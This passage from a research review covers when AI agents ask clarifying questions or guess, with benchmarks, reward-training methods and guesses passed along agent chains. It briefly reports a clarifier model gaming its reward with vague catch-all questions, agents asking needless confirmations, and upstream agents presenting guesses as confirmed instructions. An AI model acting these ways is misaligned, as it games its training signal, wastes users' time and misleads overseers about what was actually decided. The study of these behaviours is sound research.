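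The researchers then added written guidance on when and how to ask, repeated it in the system prompt, and gave each agent a second ask tool. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 rose only from 3% to 15%. Most of the gain in Codex came with a blunt command that it must ask or fail the task and a ban on inferring answers from existing code. Codex then asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. With the same wording, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and reached 12%. Trinh and colleagues conclude that Codex responds mainly to a command to ask, and Claude Code mainly to the removal of permission to infer.

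These results complicate the conjecture by Ji and colleagues that an ask tool explains why the same model asks more in one harness than in another. Three of the harnesses already had such a tool, and it made little difference until the instructions changed. The agents used the added tool more effectively than their built-in one, but the researchers changed the tools and instructions together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. All the tasks had obstacles, so an agent told to ask might do well here and still ask needless questions when a brief is complete.

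### How much an answer recovers

Every obstacle in HiL-Bench blocks success until the agent asks about it, but in ordinary work agents can get past many gaps without help. The collection by Pu and colleagues includes both kinds of gap. Of its 285 shortened briefs, 121 have outcome-critical gaps, which made every trial run fail. Another 94 have divergent gaps, which led to varying results, and the other 70 have benign gaps, which agents reliably filled in.

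The team ran the briefs with and without a simulated user who knew the removed text. The table shows pass@3 scores averaged over five models for the first two sets of tasks and four for SWE-Bench Pro.

| Tasks | Type of gap | Full brief | Shortened brief, no user | Shortened brief, with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Outcome-critical | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| | Divergent | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
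| | Benign | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TheAgentCompany | Outcome-critical | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| | Divergent | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| | Benign | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Outcome-critical | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| | Divergent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| | Benign | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Access to a user helped mainly when the gap in the brief was outcome-critical. In those cases, it recovered 62% of the lost success on MCP-Atlas, 43% on SWE-Bench Pro and 24% on TheAgentCompany. It recovered none when the gap was benign.

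The results for single models suggest two reasons why recovery was incomplete. On SWE-Bench Pro, the main problem was that agents didn't ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its score on outcome-critical gaps rose from 0 to 0.71, almost the 0.72 it reached with full briefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its runs, and its score rose only from 0.45 to 0.48. In the long office tasks of TheAgentCompany, something usually went wrong even when the agent had asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its runs there, but its score rose only from 0.05 to 0.17, far below the 0.54 it reached with full briefs.

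Sonnet's 0.45 without any answers also shows that whether a brief is "outcome-critical" depends on the agent. Pu and colleagues assigned the labels by observing certain agents, and another agent can sometimes find or guess what those agents missed.

The team compared how efficiently the models asked by dividing each model's gain by the number of questions it asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both solved 32 more of the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks with a user than without one, but Sonnet asked about six questions for each additional task and GPT-5.2 about 14. Gemini 3 Pro had the best ratio of all on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of its runs, but that ratio is based on a gain of about four tasks.

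An average per question doesn't show how much one more question would help. A separate experiment gives some idea of this, in which Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user and measured how much of each MCP-Atlas task it completed.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in work completed |
|---|---|---|
| A busy executive, to interrupt only if a mistake is otherwise certain | 124 | 16.7 points |
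| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| A supervisor who is waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, but the next 80 questions added only 2.3. If each question takes the same amount of the user's time, the agent should stop well before it runs out of things to ask. Sonnet also chose sensibly when to ask. It asked about once per run when the gap was critical to the outcome and the supervisor was waiting, and about once in five runs when the gap was benign and the executive was busy. A note of two or three sentences in the prompt was enough to make it more responsive to how much a question seemed likely to burden the user.

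Whether a brief omits a detail or states it vaguely also matters. In trial runs on TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the briefs from which the experimenters had deleted a detail, but 19.2% of those where they had replaced it with vague words such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that agents tend to make confident assumptions about vague phrases, whereas an obvious omission may prompt them to ask, which would make vague briefs more dangerous.

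A language model also judged the questions. The fault it flagged most often was packing several questions into one message, though a busy person may prefer one message to three. The judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary details in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. Among failed runs, asking too little was the more frequent fault. The judge found it in 48% of those runs, compared with 26% overall.

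### Searching instead of asking

An agent that suspects a gap can keep looking for the answer itself. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, studied this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several linked web searches. The team made one to three steps in each chain of searches ambiguous or slightly false. One question originally concerned a game by the Chinese studio Pathea Games that had won a certain bronze prize. The agents were told only that the game had "won an award", which fits two of the studio's games. An agent that picks the wrong game still finds a real publisher in the next step and continues from there, so nothing later in the search exposes the error. If the agent asks, the simulated user names the prize.

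The best of 11 models answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. When the prompt warned about possible ambiguity, the average for the ten models with usable results rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. In a separate check, five models scored 27 to 40 percentage points higher when the questions contained no ambiguity, so the agents could usually handle the searches themselves.

Tao and colleagues then sorted the agents' behaviour at 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models had all reached.

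| What the agent did at the ambiguous step | Average success at that step |
|---|---|
| Searched up to three times and guessed | 56.5% |
| Searched more than three times and guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched and then asked | 93.4% |

For eight of the nine models (all but MiniMax-M2.7), agents that searched longer before guessing did slightly worse than those that guessed early. This doesn't show that searching does harm, because agents probably search longer when a step is hard, the average difference is under five points, and some groups contain fewer than 30 cases. A safer conclusion is that the additional searches didn't settle the ambiguity. An agent can learn from the web that a studio has two award-winning games, but not which one the user had in mind.

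The difference between guessing and asking is much larger, and it grows along a chain of steps. If an agent has a 52% chance of getting each of three ambiguous steps right, it gets through all three 14% of the time. At 93.4% per step, it gets through 81% of the time. These figures assume that the steps are independent, and they depend on a simulated user whose clue always identifies the right candidate.

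When agents asked, they mostly asked about the real ambiguity. Without a warning in the prompt, 79 to 95% of the steps at which they asked included a question about it, depending on the model. Qwen3.6-Max had the highest share but asked only 0.07 times per task. In HiL-Bench, by contrast, precision was between 25% and 69%. The right question is probably obvious when a search returns two candidates, or when the target is vague, as in the tests by Ji and colleagues. It is harder to find when a task has many possible gaps and most of them don't matter.

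### Facts that change the plan

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can pick out the gaps that matter. Ask2Decide, their test, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts about the day that the records lack. The agent can ask questions before it submits a plan, and the prompt includes a warning that the first plan will count.

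These are optimisation problems, so a program can calculate the best plan and compare any other plan with it. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. From this, the researchers derive what it costs not to know a fact:

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the records are right, loss if the hidden fact holds)

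An agent that doesn't know which of two cases applies can choose the plan whose worse case is least bad. The regret is the loss in that worse case. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is 0 and asking which case applies is useless, like the information in Howard's example that would leave the company's bid unchanged. Unlike Howard's method, this method needs no probabilities.

A fact can matter to the user and still not be worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing it leads to a regret of 0.093.

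The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, the fact that one vehicle must return by 10:00 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A limit of 25 minutes per ride has a regret of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. An agent therefore can't work from a fixed list of important questions.

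The tasks also include "twins", facts that resemble the relevant ones but never change the best plan, to test whether agents ask selectively. For example, a twin in the ride task is that the second vehicle has to be back by 10:40. An agent that asks about everything should uncover relevant facts and twins equally often. The next table shows what four models learned before their first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Final plan infeasible |
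|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

When the same models had all the facts from the start, only 5 to 28% of their plans were infeasible. Most failures therefore came from missing information, though DeepSeek also had trouble with some of the larger problems when nothing was missing.

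The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52% of the relevant facts and 32 to 41% of the twins. This small preference for relevant facts is uncertain because the margins of error overlap, and it disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. Asking more questions didn't help because the agent had no good way of choosing which ones to ask.

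The agents had access to a solver, a program that calculates optimal plans, so they could have solved a problem with and without a suspected change and asked about the change only if the best plan was different. The researchers suggest ranking questions this way but haven't yet tested it.

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, although Scale's leaderboard lists it at 56.3% on HiL-Bench, where success practically requires asking them. The instructions in both tests encouraged questions. A model that readily asks questions when repairing a program may therefore ask none when planning a delivery route, and one good score is weak evidence of how it will behave on other tasks.

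Ask2Decide is harder than many workplaces because a question gets an answer only if it concerns one particular object. This rule stops the agent from uncovering every hidden fact with a single catch-all question. HiL-Bench rejects broad questions for a similar reason. But a real dispatcher might happily answer "has anything changed today?", which would be the most efficient question to ask. Both tests therefore measure how well agents choose narrow questions, and may underestimate what agents could learn from a cooperative person.

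The agent could revise a rejected plan up to twice. This helped even GLM-5.3 Flash, because a rejection shows that something is wrong even if the agent hasn't asked about it. On the smaller tasks, the other three models repaired nearly all the damage, but on the larger ones every model still lost most of the possible score. The study ran each model once per task, and the researchers describe it as ongoing work.

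### How well simulated users stand in for people

Most of these results depend on simulated users, which can be unusually helpful. When Gulati and colleagues let agents ask freely, the simulated user returned the exact text the experimenters had removed.

To see how people differ from a simulated operator, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the planning tasks. The participants wrote 321 replies to an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their replies were about a third shorter than those of a simulated operator with a simple prompt. The two differed most after the agent had proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies to wrong plans, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. The simulated operator left out the fact in 7% of its replies to wrong plans.

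This might suggest that simulated users make agents look far too successful, but the plans differed less than the replies.

| Operator | First plan infeasible | Final plan infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Simulated operator | 48.5% | 6.1% |

First plans were worse with the simulated operator than with people, possibly in part because people disclosed slightly more facts per reply. Final plans were about equally good, with six infeasible plans in 79 sessions with people and four in 66 simulated runs. The participants had help that real users lack: a list of the hidden facts, an automatic check of each plan, and optional hints about which fact a question concerned. People who must remember the facts and spot the errors themselves would probably be less reliable.

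The team then used the recorded sessions to build a simulated operator that behaves more like the participants. It leaves out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans, and across 11 measures it differs from people about half as much, on average, as the simple version does. On 24 tasks with the same agent, the new operator led to more infeasible first plans (16 compared with 14) but more optimal final plans (20 compared with 17). When the agent received all the facts at the start, at most two first plans were infeasible with either operator. Missing facts thus seem to do great damage with either operator, but exact recovery rates depend on who answers.

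Simulated users can also make things up. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. An agent that follows a contradictory answer can lose points. Runs with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

In the same test, agents often wasted questions or failed to benefit from the answers. Of 609 questions, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about no requirement at all. When an agent asked about an omitted requirement, it eventually met that requirement in 14 of 20 cases on tasks that called for an action, but in only 10 of 33 on tasks that called for information.

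Simulated users distort some findings more than others. Whether an agent asks its first question depends little on who will answer it. Estimates of how much an answer helps, such as the 93.4% success rate in DiscoBench, are probably too high, because real answers are often less precise. Findings about agents that act first and rely on corrections are the most likely to be distorted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, for example, found that corrections let an agent ask fewer questions, but their simulated users may have corrected it more helpfully than people would.

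In a delegation chain, the answer may come from another agent. Its replies might resemble a simulated user's more than a person's, since language models write both, but the agent may not have the missing fact.

In the Sydney example, unhelpful corrections can remove almost all of the advantage of guessing first. When the employee caught nine out of ten wrong airports and each correction cost $10, guessing and reporting the assumption cost $8.70 on average, compared with $10 for asking first. Suppose that in 43% of corrections the employee says only that the airport is wrong, so the booking agent needs another $10 question to learn the right one. The average correction then costs $14.30, and guessing costs 0.3 × (0.9 × $14.30 + 0.1 × $200) = $9.86 on average, which is only $0.14 less than asking first.

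## Why models guess, and how they are trained to ask

Many of the agents that guessed in these experiments could have asked somebody instead. Possible explanations are training that rewards finished tasks, tests that give full credit for a lucky guess, raters who prefer an immediate answer, and instructions that tell agents to keep going. Several research groups have tried to change this behaviour by rewarding good questions. Their experiments all use a single agent or model and a simulated user, so any conclusions about delegation chains are inferences.

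### Why guessing pays

Suppose a developer trains the booking agent on requests that omit the departure airport. The agent gets 1 point for the right ticket and 0 for anything else, and nobody answers its questions. Guessing the head office airport scores 0.7 points on average, because 70% of travellers leave from there, and asking scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would score higher on average than asking.

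In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. Suppose four attempts buy the head-office ticket and a fifth asks. If the traveller leaves from head office, the average score is 0.8 and the attempt that asks scores 0, so training makes asking less likely. If the traveller leaves from somewhere else, all five attempts score 0 and training changes nothing. Across tasks like this, training therefore sometimes makes asking less likely and never makes it more likely.

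The developer could subtract k points for a wrong ticket. Guessing would then earn 0.7 − 0.3k points on average, so asking would be better if k is above about 2.3. Alternatively, the developer could have someone answer the question and then score the finished booking. Asking would then earn 1 point and guessing 0.7.

But providing answers may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model on queries about financial tables, with a simulated user who knew what each query meant. When they rewarded only the final answer, the model learned to ask about just 8.7% of ambiguous queries. The starting model had asked about none, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour a model tries. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding only the final answer leaves a model guessing, though it comes from one small model.

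Benchmarks often score agents in the same way, and some reward guessing even more. Pass@3, for example, counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so an agent whose guesses are right half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing if the attempts are independent. HiL-Bench avoids this by using only tasks that models rarely solve without asking. Benchmark scoring often favours guessing, but that doesn't prove it caused today's models to guess.

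Models also learn from ratings of their replies. A rater who compares an answer with a clarifying question can't see the better answer that the question might have led to. Li and colleagues mention one remedy, simulating the next turns of the conversation before deciding which reply is better. Deng and colleagues provide indirect evidence of a problem with ratings. They trained a model on another model's rankings of question quality, and it did worse on unfamiliar tasks than asking no questions at all. This suggests that a question can look good without being useful, but it doesn't show that human raters prefer immediate answers.

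The evidence on instructions is more direct. When Trinh and colleagues instructed Codex to ask questions and not to infer answers from existing code, its score on HiL-Bench rose sharply. The underlying model stayed the same, so training can't fully explain its earlier failure to ask.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example in its October 2025 version of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent such mistakes, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

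Zvi Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that stating assumptions and asking questions was only a "guideline" in an early 2025 version of the Spec. Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, and context can override them implicitly. A developer who told an agent to finish a job overnight might therefore override this guideline without mentioning questions.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

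Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, given an ambiguous request, a model should cover all the readings if possible, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Covering every reading works for writing an answer but not for booking a flight, since an agent can't sensibly buy a ticket from each airport.

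The new Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgment with its own. It also forbids models from delegating to get around restrictions, which is one of the few rules here that directly concern delegation chains. But OpenAI now lets users explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects.

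These are stated aims rather than measurements of how the models behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The 2025 version included the same caveat.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character than on rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while continuing to work, or making its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic adds that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay before a potentially destructive action, which is close to the basic rule for asking.

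Prompting guides can push agents toward asking or guessing. OpenAI's August 2025 guide for GPT-5 included a sample instruction telling agents that should work independently to choose the most reasonable assumption when uncertain, proceed without asking, and document the assumption for the user afterwards. The same guide recommended that agents be quicker to ask before a payment than before a search. More recently, OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advised developers to revisit skill descriptions, project instructions and task prompts to avoid overloading the context. Trimming a prompt could remove an outdated instruction to keep going, but also a fact that the agent needs.

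### The case for proceeding

People delegate work partly to avoid thinking about every detail, so questions about harmless gaps in a brief waste their time. Tang, Chen and colleagues found developers who had to tell their agents to stop asking for confirmation.

Constant questions can also make answers worse. Li and colleagues tested a model on the financial queries, most of which were clear. It scored 0.312 when it always answered at once and 0.177 when a prompt made it always ask first, on a scale that measures how closely an answer's words match the correct ones.

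An agent that records an assumption and proceeds can avoid both an interruption and a hidden error if the work is easy to undo and somebody reads the assumption in time. With the instruction to document assumptions at the end, people may read them too late, because the agent may already have deleted a database or bought a non-refundable ticket.

### CIGAsk: rewarding answers that help

CIGAsk, the method of Li and colleagues, trains a model to recognise when to ask and to choose a useful question. In one example, a user asks for an operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. A model guided only by a prompt asked for "more context", got no new information and gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then found the right figure.

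The reward has three parts. The first is the score for the final answer, from 0 to 1. The second measures how much the user's reply to a question helps:

information reward = 0.3 × [log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)]

Here P is the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. If a reply raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, the difference in logarithms is about 1.1 and the reward is 0.33. Li and colleagues limit the difference to the range −0.5 to 2 so that a single reply can't dominate training.

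This second part does nothing if the model never asks. The third part therefore depends on a label that marks each query as ambiguous or clear:

| Query | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Under this bonus alone, asking earns more on average than not asking whenever the chance that a query is ambiguous is above one third. If that chance is b, asking earns 0.6b − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3b, which are equal at b = 1/3.

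The main training set, PACIFIC, has about 15,000 queries. Each query needs a correct answer, an ambiguity label and a statement of what the user meant. GPT-4o used that statement to simulate the user. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from about 1,300 example conversations. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Answer score | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
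|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitation of examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and information reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity bonus had by far the largest effect on how often the model asked. Without it, the model also asked worse questions. It sometimes wrote a plausible answer to its own question instead of waiting for the user, or just restated the query. The information reward made questions more useful, raising the average score after a question from 0.700 to 0.768.

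Li and colleagues describe the final model as selective, but about three in five of its questions on PACIFIC would be unnecessary. Only about 16% of PACIFIC queries are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 queries the model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. Applying the same method to a different starting model, Gemma-2-9B, produced a model that asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones.

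Using a fixed copy of the model to measure P also seems to matter. When the model in training scored its own questions, the measure shifted as the model changed, and the answer score fell to 0.607. However, each result comes from a single training run, and some are odd. For example, a smaller ambiguity bonus of 0.1 led to a score of 0.702, lower than the 0.736 without any bonus. Differences of a few hundredths may therefore be due to chance.

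The method worked on two other collections of ambiguous questions, but only after the team trained a separate model on each. On two sets of general-knowledge questions new to it, the original model answered about as well as before training. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of questions in one set and 9.4% in the other. Li and colleagues take these low rates as a sign that the model doesn't ask too much. But one set comes from the same source as AmbigNQ, a collection in which 79% of questions count as ambiguous, so the model may also have missed many real ambiguities.

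### Information gain: rewarding knowledge of the goal

Deng and colleagues trained a separate model, called a clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of an agent. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier reads the history and either asks the user a question or stays silent. The reward for asking is the change in the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's true goal after the user replies, and the reward for staying silent is 0.

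In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. A question that only confirms the exchange scores −0.05, because the reply contains nothing new. Asking how the customer wants to pay scores 0.65, because the reply includes the gift card number.

This method requires the user's full goal but no labels for ambiguity. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 2,676 decision points from 500 simulated customer-service conversations in a shop. They tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The training data included no airline conversations.

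Early in Deng and colleagues' work, the clarifier learned to earn rewards by asking vague questions. When it asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the cooperative simulated user revealed the next part of its goal. The clarifier soon asked little else. The researchers solved this by training it with a stricter simulated user that answers vague questions with "No, that's all." In tests they went back to the cooperative user. The table shows how often an agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded.

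| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Times consulted per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's quality rankings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the reply | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the change in that probability | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The trained clarifier asked fewer questions than the untrained one and helped more, but the gains were only about two shop tasks and one or two airline tasks. Missing information also wasn't this agent's main problem, since it succeeded in only 20% of shop tasks and 16% of airline tasks even when the user stated everything at the start.

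The difference between the last two rows is puzzling, because by the paper's own formulas both versions should learn the same thing. Training compares several questions asked at the same point in a conversation, so the goal's probability before the reply is the same for all of them, and subtracting it from every score doesn't change how the questions compare. The seven-point difference on airline tasks may therefore be due to chance or to an unreported detail, and either would make the three-point gain over no clarifier less certain.

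Results with other agents are more encouraging. The clarifier helped all five agents in the study on both kinds of task. Averaging the agents' individual gains gives 3.4 percentage points, compared with 3.7 in the paper's summary. The average gain was 1.4 points on the shop tasks and 5.4 on the unfamiliar airline tasks, so the skill seems to carry over to at least one new area. But there were only 50 airline tasks, so 5.4 points means fewer than three more tasks per agent on average.

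The clarifier also asks questions only after the agent has acted, which is another weakness of the design. In one airline case, a passenger wanted an upgrade for up to $600, and it was unclear whether this limit covered only the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked the right question, but the agent had already bought the upgrade.

### CLARITI: rewarding relevant questions that users can answer

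Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that asks questions about vague software issues before a separate agent starts work. They looked for features of questions that predict the agent's success, because rewarding success directly would have required a full repair attempt of up to 30 steps for each set of questions.

They first removed different kinds of information from software issues and ran an agent on 700 of the altered issues. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated how much each kind of information mattered using Shapley values, which divide a result among the factors that contributed to it. Error messages and similar details mattered most, followed by details of how to implement the fix, but this ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

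The team argues that the most valuable information isn't what people most often omit. In the text, they report that 65% of highly vague issues lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, but their table has these two figures swapped. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable kind and the one most often missing, which weakens the argument.

They also compared questions that users could and couldn't answer. The answerable ones tended to ask for something specific that the user could see or do, such as sharing an error trace or running a command. Users are unlikely to know, for example, the internal order in which parts of a program run.

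From these findings, the team built a reward with four equally weighted parts:

reward = ¼ × (new + specific + answerable + relevant)

The first part discourages the model from asking for facts the issue already gives, such as an exit code. The second discourages it from asking the same general question about every issue, and the third from asking about internals that users can't observe. The fourth favours the kinds of information that mattered most in the earlier analysis. A set of questions that fails an early check earns nothing for the later ones.

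The training data consisted of 3,000 examples to imitate and 1,000 issues for reinforcement learning, which the researchers made by removing information from complete issues. The method requires those complete issues to determine whether a question is answerable. The researchers tested on 250 issues from different software projects, with GPT-5 as the simulated user.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable |
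|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI, imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI, no reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI, no reward for relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| CLARITI, full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Complete issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI, a much smaller model than GPT-5, matched its performance with 41% fewer questions. That is a useful result, even though CLARITI's lead of 1.2 percentage points is only three issues. It recovered three quarters of the success that agents lost when information was missing. About 26% of its questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's, which is consistent with it choosing more valuable questions.

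Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent, because removing the reward for answerability eliminated nearly all of the gain. The table doesn't fully support this, since GPT-5 nano's questions were unanswerable just as often, yet the agent solved 29.6% of issues with its help. Removing the reward must also have changed something else about the questions.

The gains carried over to new software projects, but the team didn't test other kinds of work. CLARITI also asks all its questions before the agent has explored the code, so it would probably miss many gaps like those in HiL-Bench, which agents usually find only while working.

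### Stakes and unreliable answers

None of these rewards depends on how much damage a wrong guess would do. CIGAsk's ambiguity bonus gives the model the same incentive to ask about a ticket that costs $20 to change as about one that costs $200. Under the basic rule, the model should need much less doubt to ask about the $200 ticket. SGP, another training method that Li and colleagues use for comparison, includes an adjustable penalty for asking, which a developer could perhaps set according to the stakes.

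The three methods also rely on a user who knows the answer. Li and colleagues tested a less reliable simulated user by replacing GPT-4o with a model of 3 billion parameters. In a check of eight cases, its replies matched what the user meant only once. The model they trained with it asked about 46% of ambiguous queries, down from 87% with GPT-4o, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. A user model with 7 billion parameters did almost as well as GPT-4o, so the simulated user can be small as long as its replies are accurate.

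This matters for delegation chains because the agent upstream may not have the missing fact. If the booking agent were trained with an assistant that guessed at airports, it might learn to stop asking, because questions that got wrong answers would earn little reward. Training with a user who always knew the airport might instead teach it to trust answers that are only guesses. None of the three studies trained a model on handovers between agents, so they don't test either possibility.

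## How a guess is passed down a chain of agents

In the Sydney case so far, the last agent in the chain makes the guess. It might notice the gap, because its brief doesn't include a departure airport. A guess by an earlier agent is harder to catch, because that agent can write the guess into the next brief, and every later agent then receives a brief that looks complete.

### From guess to instruction

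Suppose the company's head office is in Melbourne, the employee lives in Adelaide, and a third agent now handles payments. The request passes over three hops:

| Hop | Brief | What the receiver knows about the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to assistant | "Book me a flight to Sydney next week for the conference, and two nights near the venue." | Nobody has named one |
| Assistant to booking agent | "Book a return flight from Melbourne to Sydney, arriving Tuesday, and two nights within 1 km of the venue." | Melbourne |
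| Booking agent to payment agent | "Pay for the 8:00 Melbourne–Sydney flight on Tuesday and the attached hotel." | Melbourne, with a flight and a price |

Only the assistant could see what the employee had left out. It wrote "from Melbourne" in the brief, a guess with a 70% chance of being right, and replaced "near the venue" with a distance it chose itself. Under the basic rule, the booking agent should ask if it is less than 95% sure of the airport, but a brief that names Melbourne gives it no reason for doubt. Better methods for noticing gaps wouldn't help, because they look for vague or missing details. By the third hop, the airport comes with a departure time and a price, so it looks even more like the employee's decision. The booking and payment agents can both truthfully report that they followed their instructions.

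A subagent usually sees only its brief, so a thin brief causes problems. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, subagents given a bare instruction tend to search aimlessly or repeat finished work, so the harness calls for comprehensive briefs. This is good advice when the main agent has the facts, but if it lacks them, pressure to write a complete brief may lead it to guess.

The assistant could write "probably Melbourne, not confirmed", but this helps only if later agents keep the hedge. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran chains of agents in simulated company workflows. In one, a manager said something tentatively, and the hedge disappeared from 137 of 146 summaries at the first handover. If that rate is typical, most hedges are lost after one handover.

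A guess may also have more influence when it comes with a reason. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), each agent in a three-agent chain judged a case and passed its view to the next. The agents' judgments drifted by 0.097 when the full message was passed on, by 0.067 when it contained only the reasoning, and by 0.021 when it contained only the numerical stance and confidence. So "from Melbourne, since the traveller is based at head office" might persuade the booking agent more than "from Melbourne" would, but the reason also gives the agent a claim it can check in the staff records.

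### A formula for loss over several hops

If each hop loses the intended meaning with probability ε, the meaning survives one hop with probability 1 − ε and k hops with probability (1 − ε)^k. So

chance of loss after k hops = 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of ε = 0.03. The chance of loss is then 14.1% after five hops and 26.3% after ten. It would be 8.7% for the three hops of the Sydney case.

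The 3% is an assumption. Nobody has measured the actual rate, and the book lists how such losses compound along real chains as an open research question. The result depends heavily on the rate chosen. Over ten hops, the chance of loss would be 9.6% if ε were 0.01 and 65.1% if it were 0.10.

The formula also describes a different process from the one in the Sydney example. In that example, the assistant guesses wrong 30% of the time and the other agents pass its guess on unchanged, so the chance of a wrong airport is 30% after the second hop and would still be 30% after the tenth. A longer chain does more harm only if the additional agents rewrite the brief or make guesses of their own.

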